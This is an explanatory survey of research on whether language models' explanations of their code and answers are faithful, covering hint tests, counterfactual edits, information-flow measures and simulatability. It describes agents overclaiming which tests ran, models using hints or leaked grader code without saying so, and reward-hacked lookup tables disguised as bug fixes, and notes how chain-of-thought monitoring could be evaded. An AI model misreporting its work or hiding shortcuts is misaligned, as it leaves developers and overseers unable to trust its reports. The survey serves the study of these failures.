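# Faithfulness of language models' explanations of their own code and outputs

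## What a model's account of its code can be right or wrong about

A large language model is a program that continues text, including source code, so it can write software. After writing a function, it can also describe what the function does, which tests passed, and why the function takes one approach and not another. Developers rely on these descriptions more as they delegate longer tasks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that developers rarely follow each action, so the report often becomes their primary account of what changed. Research on the faithfulness of explanations examines whether such accounts match what produced the output. Much of that research developed around models that answer questions or classify sentences. Code makes part of the problem easier, since anyone can run a program and see what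 it does.

### How a model writes code, and text about code

A model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks one, the program appends it, and the computation runs again on the longer text. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, sampling settings such as temperature control how the pick is made: at a low temperature the likeliest token nearly always wins, and at a high one the others get more of a chance. The loop ends when the model emits a special end token, which is also how *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) defines the process for programs. The probability of a whole program of T tokens is then a product of one-token probabilities:

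p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

In this left-to-right design, each position has access to the positions before it but not those after it. *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) describes this design as the predominant one.

It therefore matters whether an explanation comes before or after the output it explains. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates it with a word problem in which the model could output "3" immediately, but first writes that John has five apples and gives two to Jane. This text can shape the answer, but a model may also write several lines of reasoning and then give the answer it would have given anyway. A post-hoc explanation comes after the output, so it cannot have contributed to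 it. Several current products show users only a summary of the chain of thought, which can omit a line that affected the answer.

Most model-written software now comes from coding agents. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes an agent as a language model combined with a system that supplies context, runs code, returns feedback and organises retries. For example, the model writes a request to open a file, the system opens it and adds the contents to the text, and the model then writes an edit or a command. This process may continue for hours. The transcript records the messages, tool calls and results as text. It does not include the probabilities of the tokens that were not sampled or the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally.

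### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will learn to write like people do, but nothing in its training ties its explanations to the classifier's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

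Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer and still faithfully explain how it got there. For example, a model that misreads a European date and writes that it took the first number as the month has given a correct and useful explanation of its mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing an explanation's faithfulness by asking people to rate it or by checking whether it helps them make better decisions. Ratings measure plausibility, since a reader who could already see how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. They challenge the second test with a thought experiment in which a system highlights the words that supposedly drove a model's answer. The system highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation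 when it is wrong. Users are swayed by the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though all the highlights are false as an account of the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach. An explanation is much shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which the two differ. They prefer to ask how faithful a kind of explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) similarly distinguish explanations that omit an influence on the output from explanations that misstate the influences. They argue that an omission may only reflect compression, so tests that treat every omission as unfaithfulness will overstate how often explanations are unfaithful.

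### Three kinds of account

"Explanation" covers several sorts of statement about code, and they need different evidence.

A program description states what a piece of code does. A reader can check it by inspecting the code, running it, or testing it on difficult inputs, without needing to know how the model that wrote the code works. Still, *ExplainBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether an agent's explanation enables a language model to answer questions about the code correctly, found that explanations often present incorrect patches as correct.

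A work report states what an agent did and achieved, and it can be checked against the transcript and the files the agent left behind. An overclaim is a reported action or level of completion that the agent's own transcript contradicts. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, the model GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. If the software later fails a hidden test, the software is faulty, but the study does not count the failure against a report about development testing, which may still be accurate. Yang and colleagues also label a claim unfaithful when it goes beyond what the records establish, even if nothing contradicts it outright.

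A causal account explains why the model produced this output rather than another. Neither the code nor the transcript can settle whether that account is right. The transcript may show that the agent read a certain file before making an edit, but the agent also read many other things that could have influenced it. To find out what made the difference, someone has to change a candidate cause and rerun the model, or examine the model's internal workings as it runs. Both methods are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness only through proxies with differing assumptions, so their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) take the stricter view that tests comparing a model's outputs measure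 self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

Agents often write about causes in software, such as a null pointer causing a crash. These are claims about the program, not about why the agent wrote its code, so we can check them against evidence about the program. Many claims in an agent's chain of thought are of this kind. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) identifies claims about the task, such as where a bug lies, that one can judge true or false without looking at the agent's edits. An agent can be right about the bug and still have written its fix for some other reason.

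### A constructed example: the median function

The following case is invented. A developer asks a coding agent to add a fast median function to a Python repository. The agent writes this:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    n = len(ordered)
    mid = n // 2
    if n % 2:
        return ordered[mid]
    return (ordered[mid - 1] + ordered[mid]) / 2
```

The model's closing message reads, "I used quickselect for speed and ran all the tests." Quickselect finds the middle value of a list without sorting everything. It picks one element, splits the rest into smaller and larger values, and repeats this only in the part that must contain the middle value. Its average running time is proportional to the list's length, n, while general sorting takes somewhat longer, in proportion to n log n.

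The code clearly sorts. The transcript shows that the agent ran one of fourteen test files and opened a file of helper functions with the comment "sort first, then index" at the top. To test whether the comment influenced the agent's decision to sort, a researcher runs the agent twenty times with the comment and twenty times without it. The agent sorts in nineteen of the runs with the comment and four of the runs without it. When the researcher keeps the comment but deletes the word "fast" from the request, the results barely change.

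| Claim in the message | Kind of account | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function uses quickselect | Program description | The code | False: it sorts |
| All the tests ran | Work report | The transcript | False: one file of fourteen ran |
| Speed was the reason for the method | Account of causes | Repeated runs with the comment or the request changed | False: the comment drove the choice |

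The function returns the right median for any non-empty list of ordinary numbers, and the test that ran did pass. More tests of its return values would not expose any of the three false claims.

Each of the three claims can also be true or false independently of the others, so all eight combinations are possible. If the agent had run all fourteen files, the work report would be true, but the other two claims would still be false. If the comment had said "use quickselect here" and the agent had obeyed it, the description would be true, but the stated reason would still be false. The stated reason can also be true when the description is false. This would happen if there were no comment and the request for speed led the model to choose Python's built-in sort, which runs as compiled code and often beats a hand-written quickselect on short lists. Speed would then be the real reason, but "quickselect"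 would still be the wrong name for what the code does.

Whether the code is correct is also independent of whether the model describes it accurately. If the function returned the upper of the two middle values for lists of even length, and the message said so, the description would be accurate even though the function computed the median incorrectly.

The three errors have different consequences. A developer who believes the function uses quickselect may run it on very large lists and wonder why it is slow. A developer who believes all the tests ran may merge a change that breaks another module. The false reason does the least immediate harm, but it hides that a stray comment influenced the agent, and the next agent to open that file may well follow the comment too.

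### Whether a model can explain itself at all

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) considers a model that has produced an output O and is then asked for an explanation E. The model produces E in another run, one token after another. A genuine explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, parameters or activations that went into O. If the model cannot access that information while it writes E, then E cannot reflect it, "accurately or otherwise". Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change both, but the explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism. Sarkar proposes calling such text an "exoplanation", because it stands outside the output it purports to explain and can give no more insight into it than any other text could.

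Sarkar cites, as a warning, the New York lawyers who filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. They had checked the citations by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real. That reply was a claim about the world more than about the model's workings, but for either kind of claim, a model's second statement has no special authority over its first.

Sarkar's criticism is aimed at models' explanations of what caused their outputs. Sarkar grants that for someone using a system that writes spreadsheet formulas, an explanation of the formula is far more important than one of the model's mechanism. A model can describe a formula or a function by reading it, as any competent outsider would. It can likewise report on its work by reading the transcript, provided the relevant part is still in its context. The agent in the median example could read the record of its single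 test run, so a lack of insight into its own activations does not excuse its claim about "all the tests".

For accounts of causes, the weak point in the argument is its "if" condition. When a model explains its own output O, the same weights process the same text again. The activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so the activations over O are essentially the same as when the model wrote it, unless someone has altered the earlier text. The model can draw on those activations as it writes the explanation E. A different model reading the same transcript has only the words and its own activations. Some privileged information may therefore be available to the model that wrote O, and Sarkar's phrase "theoretically impossible" looks too strong.

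The reply doesn't settle the matter, because the information may be there without the model using it. A model trained on human writing can easily write what a programmer would typically say instead, such as that it chose quickselect for speed. Parcalabescu and Frank raise the possibility that the pathways behind an answer and its explanation do not share parameters. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, cite a long line of psychological findings that people, too, often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

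This question can be tested empirically with an idea from philosophy, privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes as the special relation a person has to their own mental states. For example, you know whether you are hungry without watching yourself eat. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) turns this idea into a comparison in which a second model is given the same prompt and output as the first. If the first model has privileged access to its own state, it should report on that state more accurately than the second can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations help other models predict the explaining model's behavior, while Singh and colleagues consider the evidence for introspection itself insufficient.

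Even a clear positive result would need careful interpretation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model's advantage in predicting itself comes from access to its own learned abstractions. This access might reveal what the model tends to do, but not what happened on a particular occasion. A faithful account also doesn't strictly require privileged access. An outsider who read the median transcript could guess that the comment was responsible, and a model could correctly make the same guess about itself.

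### Model judges

A study may collect thousands of free-text explanations, and each one has to be checked for whether it mentions a certain influence or claims that a test ran. Searching for keywords is easy but crude. Zaman and Srivastava note that a chain of thought may mention a hint only in a final check, after reasoning that did not use it. Many studies therefore use a model judge, a language model instructed to read and grade each explanation. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their hand labels 80% of the time.

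Using a judge to grade explanations need not break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against judging faithfulness by how good an explanation looks. In a typical experiment, the researchers plant a hint and keep the cases where it changed the answer, so they already have evidence of the cause. The judge decides only whether the explanation acknowledges the hint. But the results depend on what counts as acknowledging it. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took 10,276 cases in which twelve models had switched to a hinted wrong answer and graded the same chains of thought in three ways. A list of text patterns counted 74.4% as faithful. The same list, backed by a panel of three model judges for the cases it missed, gave 82.6%. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

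The gap was widest for sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. The rate was 97.3% by the patterns and panel and 53.9% by Claude Sonnet 4. Young attributes the disagreement to two standards, one that requires only a mention of the hint and one that requires a sign that the answer depended on it. In the median example, the message "the other helpers here sort first, but I chose this method for speed" would meet the first standard but not the second. The choice of standard can also change the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve under the patterns and panel, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

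## Experiments that change the input or the reasoning and watch the explanation

The chains of thought those judges disagreed about came from a hint test, the most common experiment for checking whether a model reports what influenced its answer.

### The hint test

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say C, then asks it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint is the likely cause, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The score is the share of these switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

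The score excludes all other runs, which are usually the majority. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76% of instances. Many models failed to mention the cue in those runs too, but this is weaker evidence against them because a cue that didn't change the answer may have had no influence to report.

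The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which showed that features such as a suggested answer changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the biasing feature changes the answer but appears in none of the chains of thought, the reasoning stays roughly constant while the answer changes. Some of the feature's influence must then have reached the answer without passing through the written reasoning.

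Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They used six kinds of hint.

| Hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A user or a professor favours one option |
| Consistency | An earlier turn in which the model appears to have chosen the option |
| Visual pattern | A black square beside the right answer in each worked example, and beside the hinted option in the question |
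| Metadata | Tags around the question that contain an answer key |
| Grader code | A checking function that accepts only the hinted option |
| Unauthorized access | A statement that the model has gained access to the system, followed by the answer |

A model's answers vary from run to run, so some switches to the hinted option happen by chance, and in those cases there is no influence to acknowledge. Chen and colleagues correct for this. Let p be the probability that the answer moves from another option to the hinted one, q the probability that it moves from one unhinted option to a different unhinted option, and n the number of options. If chance switches spread evenly, the hinted option should receive q/(n − 2) of them. The share of switches that the hint explains is then

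α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) · p)

and the corrected score is the raw score divided by α, with a ceiling of 1. Take invented figures for a question set with four options, with p = 0.20 and q = 0.08. Chance accounts for 0.04 of the 0.20, so α is 0.8, and a raw score of 20% becomes 25%. *CRoS* (2026), which tests a training method, reduces the problem by design. It asks open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to guess the hinted wrong answer.

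Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%, averaged over the kinds of hint. For the group of hints that includes unauthorized access, the rates were 41% and 19%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The team's forum summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, adds that the rate was lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on the easier exam questions of MMLU, by 44% for Claude and 32% for R1 in relative terms.

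The team also tried to raise the acknowledgement rate with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They rewarded an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would learn to rely on its reasoning and so report more of it. The rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

Another set of training runs rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to exploit this on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the environments, it mentioned the exploit in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time, and it often invented an argument for the wrong option. These runs are the most relevant to software, where an agent may also earn its reward from a flawed check. They suggest that training can make a shortcut routine even when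 the model rarely mentions it in its reasoning.

### Repeating the test on other models

Anthropic stated in later system cards, the reports that accompany its model releases, that newer Claude models hardly used the hints any more, so the test was no longer informative. A 2026 replication on thirty models contradicts this. All ten Claude models tested still followed hints, though the newer ones did so less than the 2025 models. The newer ones also followed wrong hints less than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, almost never gave in to a user's mistaken opinion, but it often followed what looked like leaked grading code.

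All thirty models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of about 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because a correct hint only counts on a question that the model first got wrong, and a model asked again sometimes finds the right answer without a hint. The correction for chance doesn't account for these switches, which favour the correct option instead of spreading evenly across the options. After the replication dropped every question that a model ever solved when asked again, the median gap was still 19 points. When a model gives a sound explanation of good code, it may therefore have taken the code from somewhere else and constructed the argument afterwards.

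The figures for DeepSeek-R1 did not replicate. R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and its reasoning looked far more faithful. The choice of judge may explain part of the difference in faithfulness. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the main results. When Claude 3 Opus, a model from nearer the time of the original study, graded the same R1 transcripts, the faithfulness rate came close to the original one.

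Two judges reached opposite but defensible verdicts on whether R1's reasoning in one transcript was faithful. The question is about an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin and is competent to do so. R1 reasons repeatedly that the hospital should respect her refusal, which is option C. It notes that the leaked grading code accepts only B, considers choosing B for that reason, and settles on C at the end of its private reasoning. Its visible response then argues for B, a court-appointed guardian, without mentioning the code. Opus 4.8 counted the reasoning as faithful because it mentions the code and the answer then follows the code. Claude 3 Opus counted it as unfaithful because the reasoning argues against using the code.

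Judges also can't read the full reasoning of many current models. In the replication, every GPT and Gemini model exposed only a summary of its reasoning, as did four of the newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The GPT-5.6 models often followed incorrect hints and rarely acknowledged them, but their full reasoning may have mentioned hints that the summaries left out.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid this problem because their full reasoning is visible. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve of them on 498 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, though Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention. The rate also varied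 by type of hint, from 35.5% for appeals to the model's own earlier answer to 77.7% for grader hints and 79.4% for answers from unauthorized access. Young had expected models to mention subtle hints least often, but the rates instead differed between hints that applied social pressure and hints that involved breaking rules.

Most people who use a model read its answer and skip the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched both the reasoning and the answer for keywords related to the hint.

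| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Relevant keywords appeared in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. The keyword lists included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are much more likely to appear by chance in a reasoning text of several thousand tokens than in a short answer. But the difference in length can hardly explain why none of the 819 answers mentioned a hint. A coding agent's closing message is this kind of answer, so it may omit influences that appear in the agent's reasoning.

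### Changing what is already in the question

Planted hints are artificial, and they only test influences that the researcher thought of planting. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead test the influence of information already in the question. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 has to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chooses the woman in 74% of 100 trials and cites skills, traits and age. When the researchers swap the genders and change nothing else, it chooses the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations mentions gender.

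To do this systematically, a second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as age, gender and skills, and rewrites the question with one concept changed at a time. Each concept C in a question x then gets two numbers. The causal effect measures how much the distribution of answers Y shifts when the concept takes a different value c′:

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D_KL( P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

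D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the share of explanations, across the original and changed questions, that present the concept as a reason. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. In the nursing example, the first candidate's share rises from 26% to 70%, so gender has a causal effect of 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, but an explanation-implied effect of zero.

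Unlike a hint test, this comparison can also expose an explanation that attributes the answer to a factor that had little effect on it. On medical questions, Matton and colleagues found that explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the decision. On a social bias task, the explanations hid the influence of social bias and, less predictably, of safety measures.

A correlation ignores scale, however, so a model that rarely mentions any concept can score well if it mentions the influential ones slightly more often than the others. The divergence also has no upper limit, while EE lies between 0 and 1. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) therefore replaces the divergence with total variation distance, which has the same range as EE and is 0.44 for the nurses.

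In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automate the search for influences on a model's decisions that the model does not mention. A language model reads a small sample of job, loan or university applications and proposes attributes that might affect a decision. The pipeline then writes paired versions of each application, one that promotes the attribute and one that removes or reduces it, and counts how often the decision flips in each direction. An attribute counts as an unverbalized bias if flips in one direction significantly outnumber flips in the other and the model cites the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. Dismissing the attribute as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but repeating it while summarising the application does not.

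For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. For two applications with identical finances, it described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. In hiring, QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish by 4 points without citing the language.

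These effects are small, and a third of the detected biases have confidence intervals that include zero. Most of the attributes that did not qualify as hidden biases for a given model were excluded because the model cited them. So the study is better evidence that unmentioned influences exist in ordinary inputs than that most influences go unmentioned. The method would suit code well. The reruns in the median example, with and without the comment about sorting, were a small experiment of this kind.

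*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) tests 75 models by inserting a single word into the input and recording whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. The score, called phi-CCT, is the correlation between these two yes-or-no records. Suppose 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 15 of those 20 and 20 of the other 80. The correlation is then about 0.42. A model cannot raise its score by mentioning every word, because the score depends on mentioning words that changed the answer more often than words that did not.

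Larger models were more faithful on this test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern on a different task, in which a model edits an input so that its own answer should change. Model size correlated at 0.87 with how often the answer did change. Young, by contrast, found almost no relation between model size and how often models acknowledged hints. Picking out the words that matter is partly a skill, and larger models are better at it. Whether a model acknowledges that it copied an answer seems to depend more on how its developers trained it.

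### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the question the same and changed the model's reasoning. They cut chains of thought short after each sentence and asked for the answer. They also inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

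How much the reasoning mattered depended on the task. The chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the model was not using the extra tokens for computation that the text didn't show. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their reasoning, presumably because they could already answer without it. This does not conflict with the results on inserted words, because a model that needs no written reasoning may still be able to identify which words influenced its answer.

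Editing the reasoning in this way shows whether it contributes to the answer, but not whether it is a full account. Zaman and Srivastava use this distinction to argue against the hint test. They took chains of thought that counted as unfaithful under the test and replaced them with an ellipsis. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In those cases, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

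They also generated many chains of thought for each hinted question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in sixteen attempts was close to 90%. With metadata and black squares, extra attempts barely helped. They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But I would expect a steep rise like the one for the professor's opinion from arithmetic alone, because a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its attempts has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in sixteen. A developer normally reads one explanation, so the rate for a single attempt is what matters in practice.

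*Thought Branches* (2025) examines where in the reasoning a hint takes effect by restarting the model from different points in its own chain of thought and comparing the resulting answers. This can distinguish a hint that causes one obvious error from a hint that slightly biases many sentences, which would be hard for any reader to spot.

### Reasoning as a channel between question and answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a more general approach that needs no planted hint. While a model writes its answer A, it can draw on both the prompt P and the chain of thought C. Information from the prompt can therefore reach the answer through the reasoning, or bypass it. They set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

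- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning largely determines the answer. In symbols, the entropy H(A | C), which measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer, is low.
- **Completeness:** once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A chain of thought violates completeness if it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer, and it violates necessity if the answer was already settled without it. The team estimates sufficiency by having a separate model predict the answer from the reasoning. For completeness and necessity, they either block the answer's access to the prompt or to the reasoning, or measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each.

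As a check, Jia and colleagues compared two models that acknowledged hints at very different rates, 89.4% and 54.3%. The sensitivity measures ranked the two models as expected, but the blocking measure for necessity ranked them in the reverse order. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are still indirect signs of what happens inside a model.

They also applied this idea to training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens any route to the right answer, including one that bypasses the reasoning. In their most successful variant, CoT Gradient, only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to updating the model's parameters. They tested it on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. It mentioned hints much more often when trained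 with CoT Gradient, and solved more of the problems with wrong hints.

In the code experiment, a model received a faulty program with visible tests and earned a reward for passing them. Under every version of the training, the model soon wrote programs that passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Many of these programs were lookup tables that returned the expected output for each visible test. After ordinary training, the model discussed edge cases in its reasoning and almost never revealed the lookup table. After training with CoT Gradient, it revealed the table far more often but still wrote one.

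The main measure counts a lookup table as disclosed if its code appears in the chain of thought, even if the prose misdescribes it. In a published example, the model includes the table in its reasoning but introduces it as a corrected version of the program. A reader who relies on the prose without checking the code will still believe that the model fixed the bug. This example may not be typical, because a model judge asked whether the reasoning explicitly revealed the shortcut found near-complete disclosure with CoT Gradient.

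The effect also carried over to a trick that was absent from training. After training on ordinary mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model followed wrong hints about as often with CoT Gradient as without it. With CoT Gradient, its reasoning kept showing the hint's influence, while the conventionally trained model's reasoning showed it less over time. All the models in these experiments were small, with at most 12 billion parameters.

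### Whether a hint is too easy to use

The main objection to hint tests is that using a hint takes almost no reasoning. A model can copy an answer from a metadata tag in the single pass that produces the next token, without writing any reasoning. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argues that we can therefore learn little from the results about the cases that matter most for safety, such as planning a deception in several steps, which a model could not do without its chain of thought. Anthropic partly agrees, noting that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning.

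METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the idea in August 2025 by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that it was using one. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this finding, since the reasoning mattered most on algebra problems that the model could rarely solve without it.

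The drop in acknowledgement on GPQA is consistent with this, because a hint is as easy to copy on a hard question as on an easy one. The drop shows that the difficulty of the easiest route to an answer matters, rather than the difficulty of the question. A hint, a leaked test or an existing solution in the repository can make a hard problem easy, and the model can then write out a plausible derivation that it did not need.

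METR's finding is also about detection, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. A monitor may infer from a suspicious calculation that a model used a clue, even if the model's explanation never admits it. This helps catch misconduct, but it is less useful to someone reading the explanation to learn why the code looks as it does. The same comment identifies models that reason more within a single pass, or in a form that people cannot read, as the biggest threat to this kind of monitoring.

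Code raises a further difficulty because the program is a long text that the model writes one token at a time. The model can use the program to do work that would otherwise have to appear in its reasoning, as conventionally trained models did when they wrote their lookup tables straight into the answer. Many of the choices that developers ask about also require no extended reasoning. An agent that reads the comment "sort first, then index" can begin its median function with a call to `sorted`, and the task doesn't require it to mention the comment.

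## Whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do

When an agent writes that it chose a median algorithm for speed, a developer may infer that it would have chosen differently if the request had not included the word "fast". The reruns showed that this inference is wrong in the median example. Several research groups have tested whether explanations support such predictions. They show an observer a model's explanation of one answer, ask the observer to predict what the model will do in a related case, and then run the model on that case.

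### Measuring the gain

Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts what the model will do with a changed input. The counterfactual test is more demanding because an explanation can't pass just by revealing the original output.

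An explanation can be good even if the behaviour it describes isn't sensible. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that claims to refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but if the claim is accurate, anyone can use it to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

An observer may also guess right without any explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore compares predictions made with and without it, and defines the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) as

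NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The NSG is the accuracy a predictor gains from reading the explanation, divided by the most it could have gained. Suppose a predictor gets 70% of related cases right when it sees only the model's original answer, and 79% when it also reads the explanation. It has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 30%. If it had started at 85%, the same 9-point gain would give an NSG of 60%. A negative score means that the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

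### What the explanations added

The study used seven public datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas in traffic. The researchers turned each record into a short description and a question with two possible answers, such as whether the patient has heart disease. For most datasets, they looked for related records that differed from the original in at most two features. This kept the related cases realistic, whereas random edits can produce medically implausible patients. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the questions and explained their answers, and five smaller models made the predictions on 7,000 pairs of questions.

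Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they gave the predictors chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. The gain varied widely by subject, with an average NSG of 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas.

Even perfect explanations would not score 100%, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. To estimate the ceiling, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer. The ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which had scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, which had scored 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

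Some explanations, which the paper calls highly misleading, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. They made up 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and about 6 to 9% for the larger models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures and did not mention gender. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, killing the men.

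Unlike that example, which suggests a concealed bias, most of the misleading cases seem to reflect the models' trouble describing how they weighed the relevant facts. On the income questions, a change in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while a change in sex, race or age made no difference.

The NSG rose with each increase in size among the six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise with size in the Gemma 3 family, but the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that size helps only up to a modest level of capability.

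All seven datasets consist of questions with two possible answers, and none involves code. The researchers consider extending this to free text an open problem, so no comparable figure exists yet for an agent's explanation of a change to a repository.

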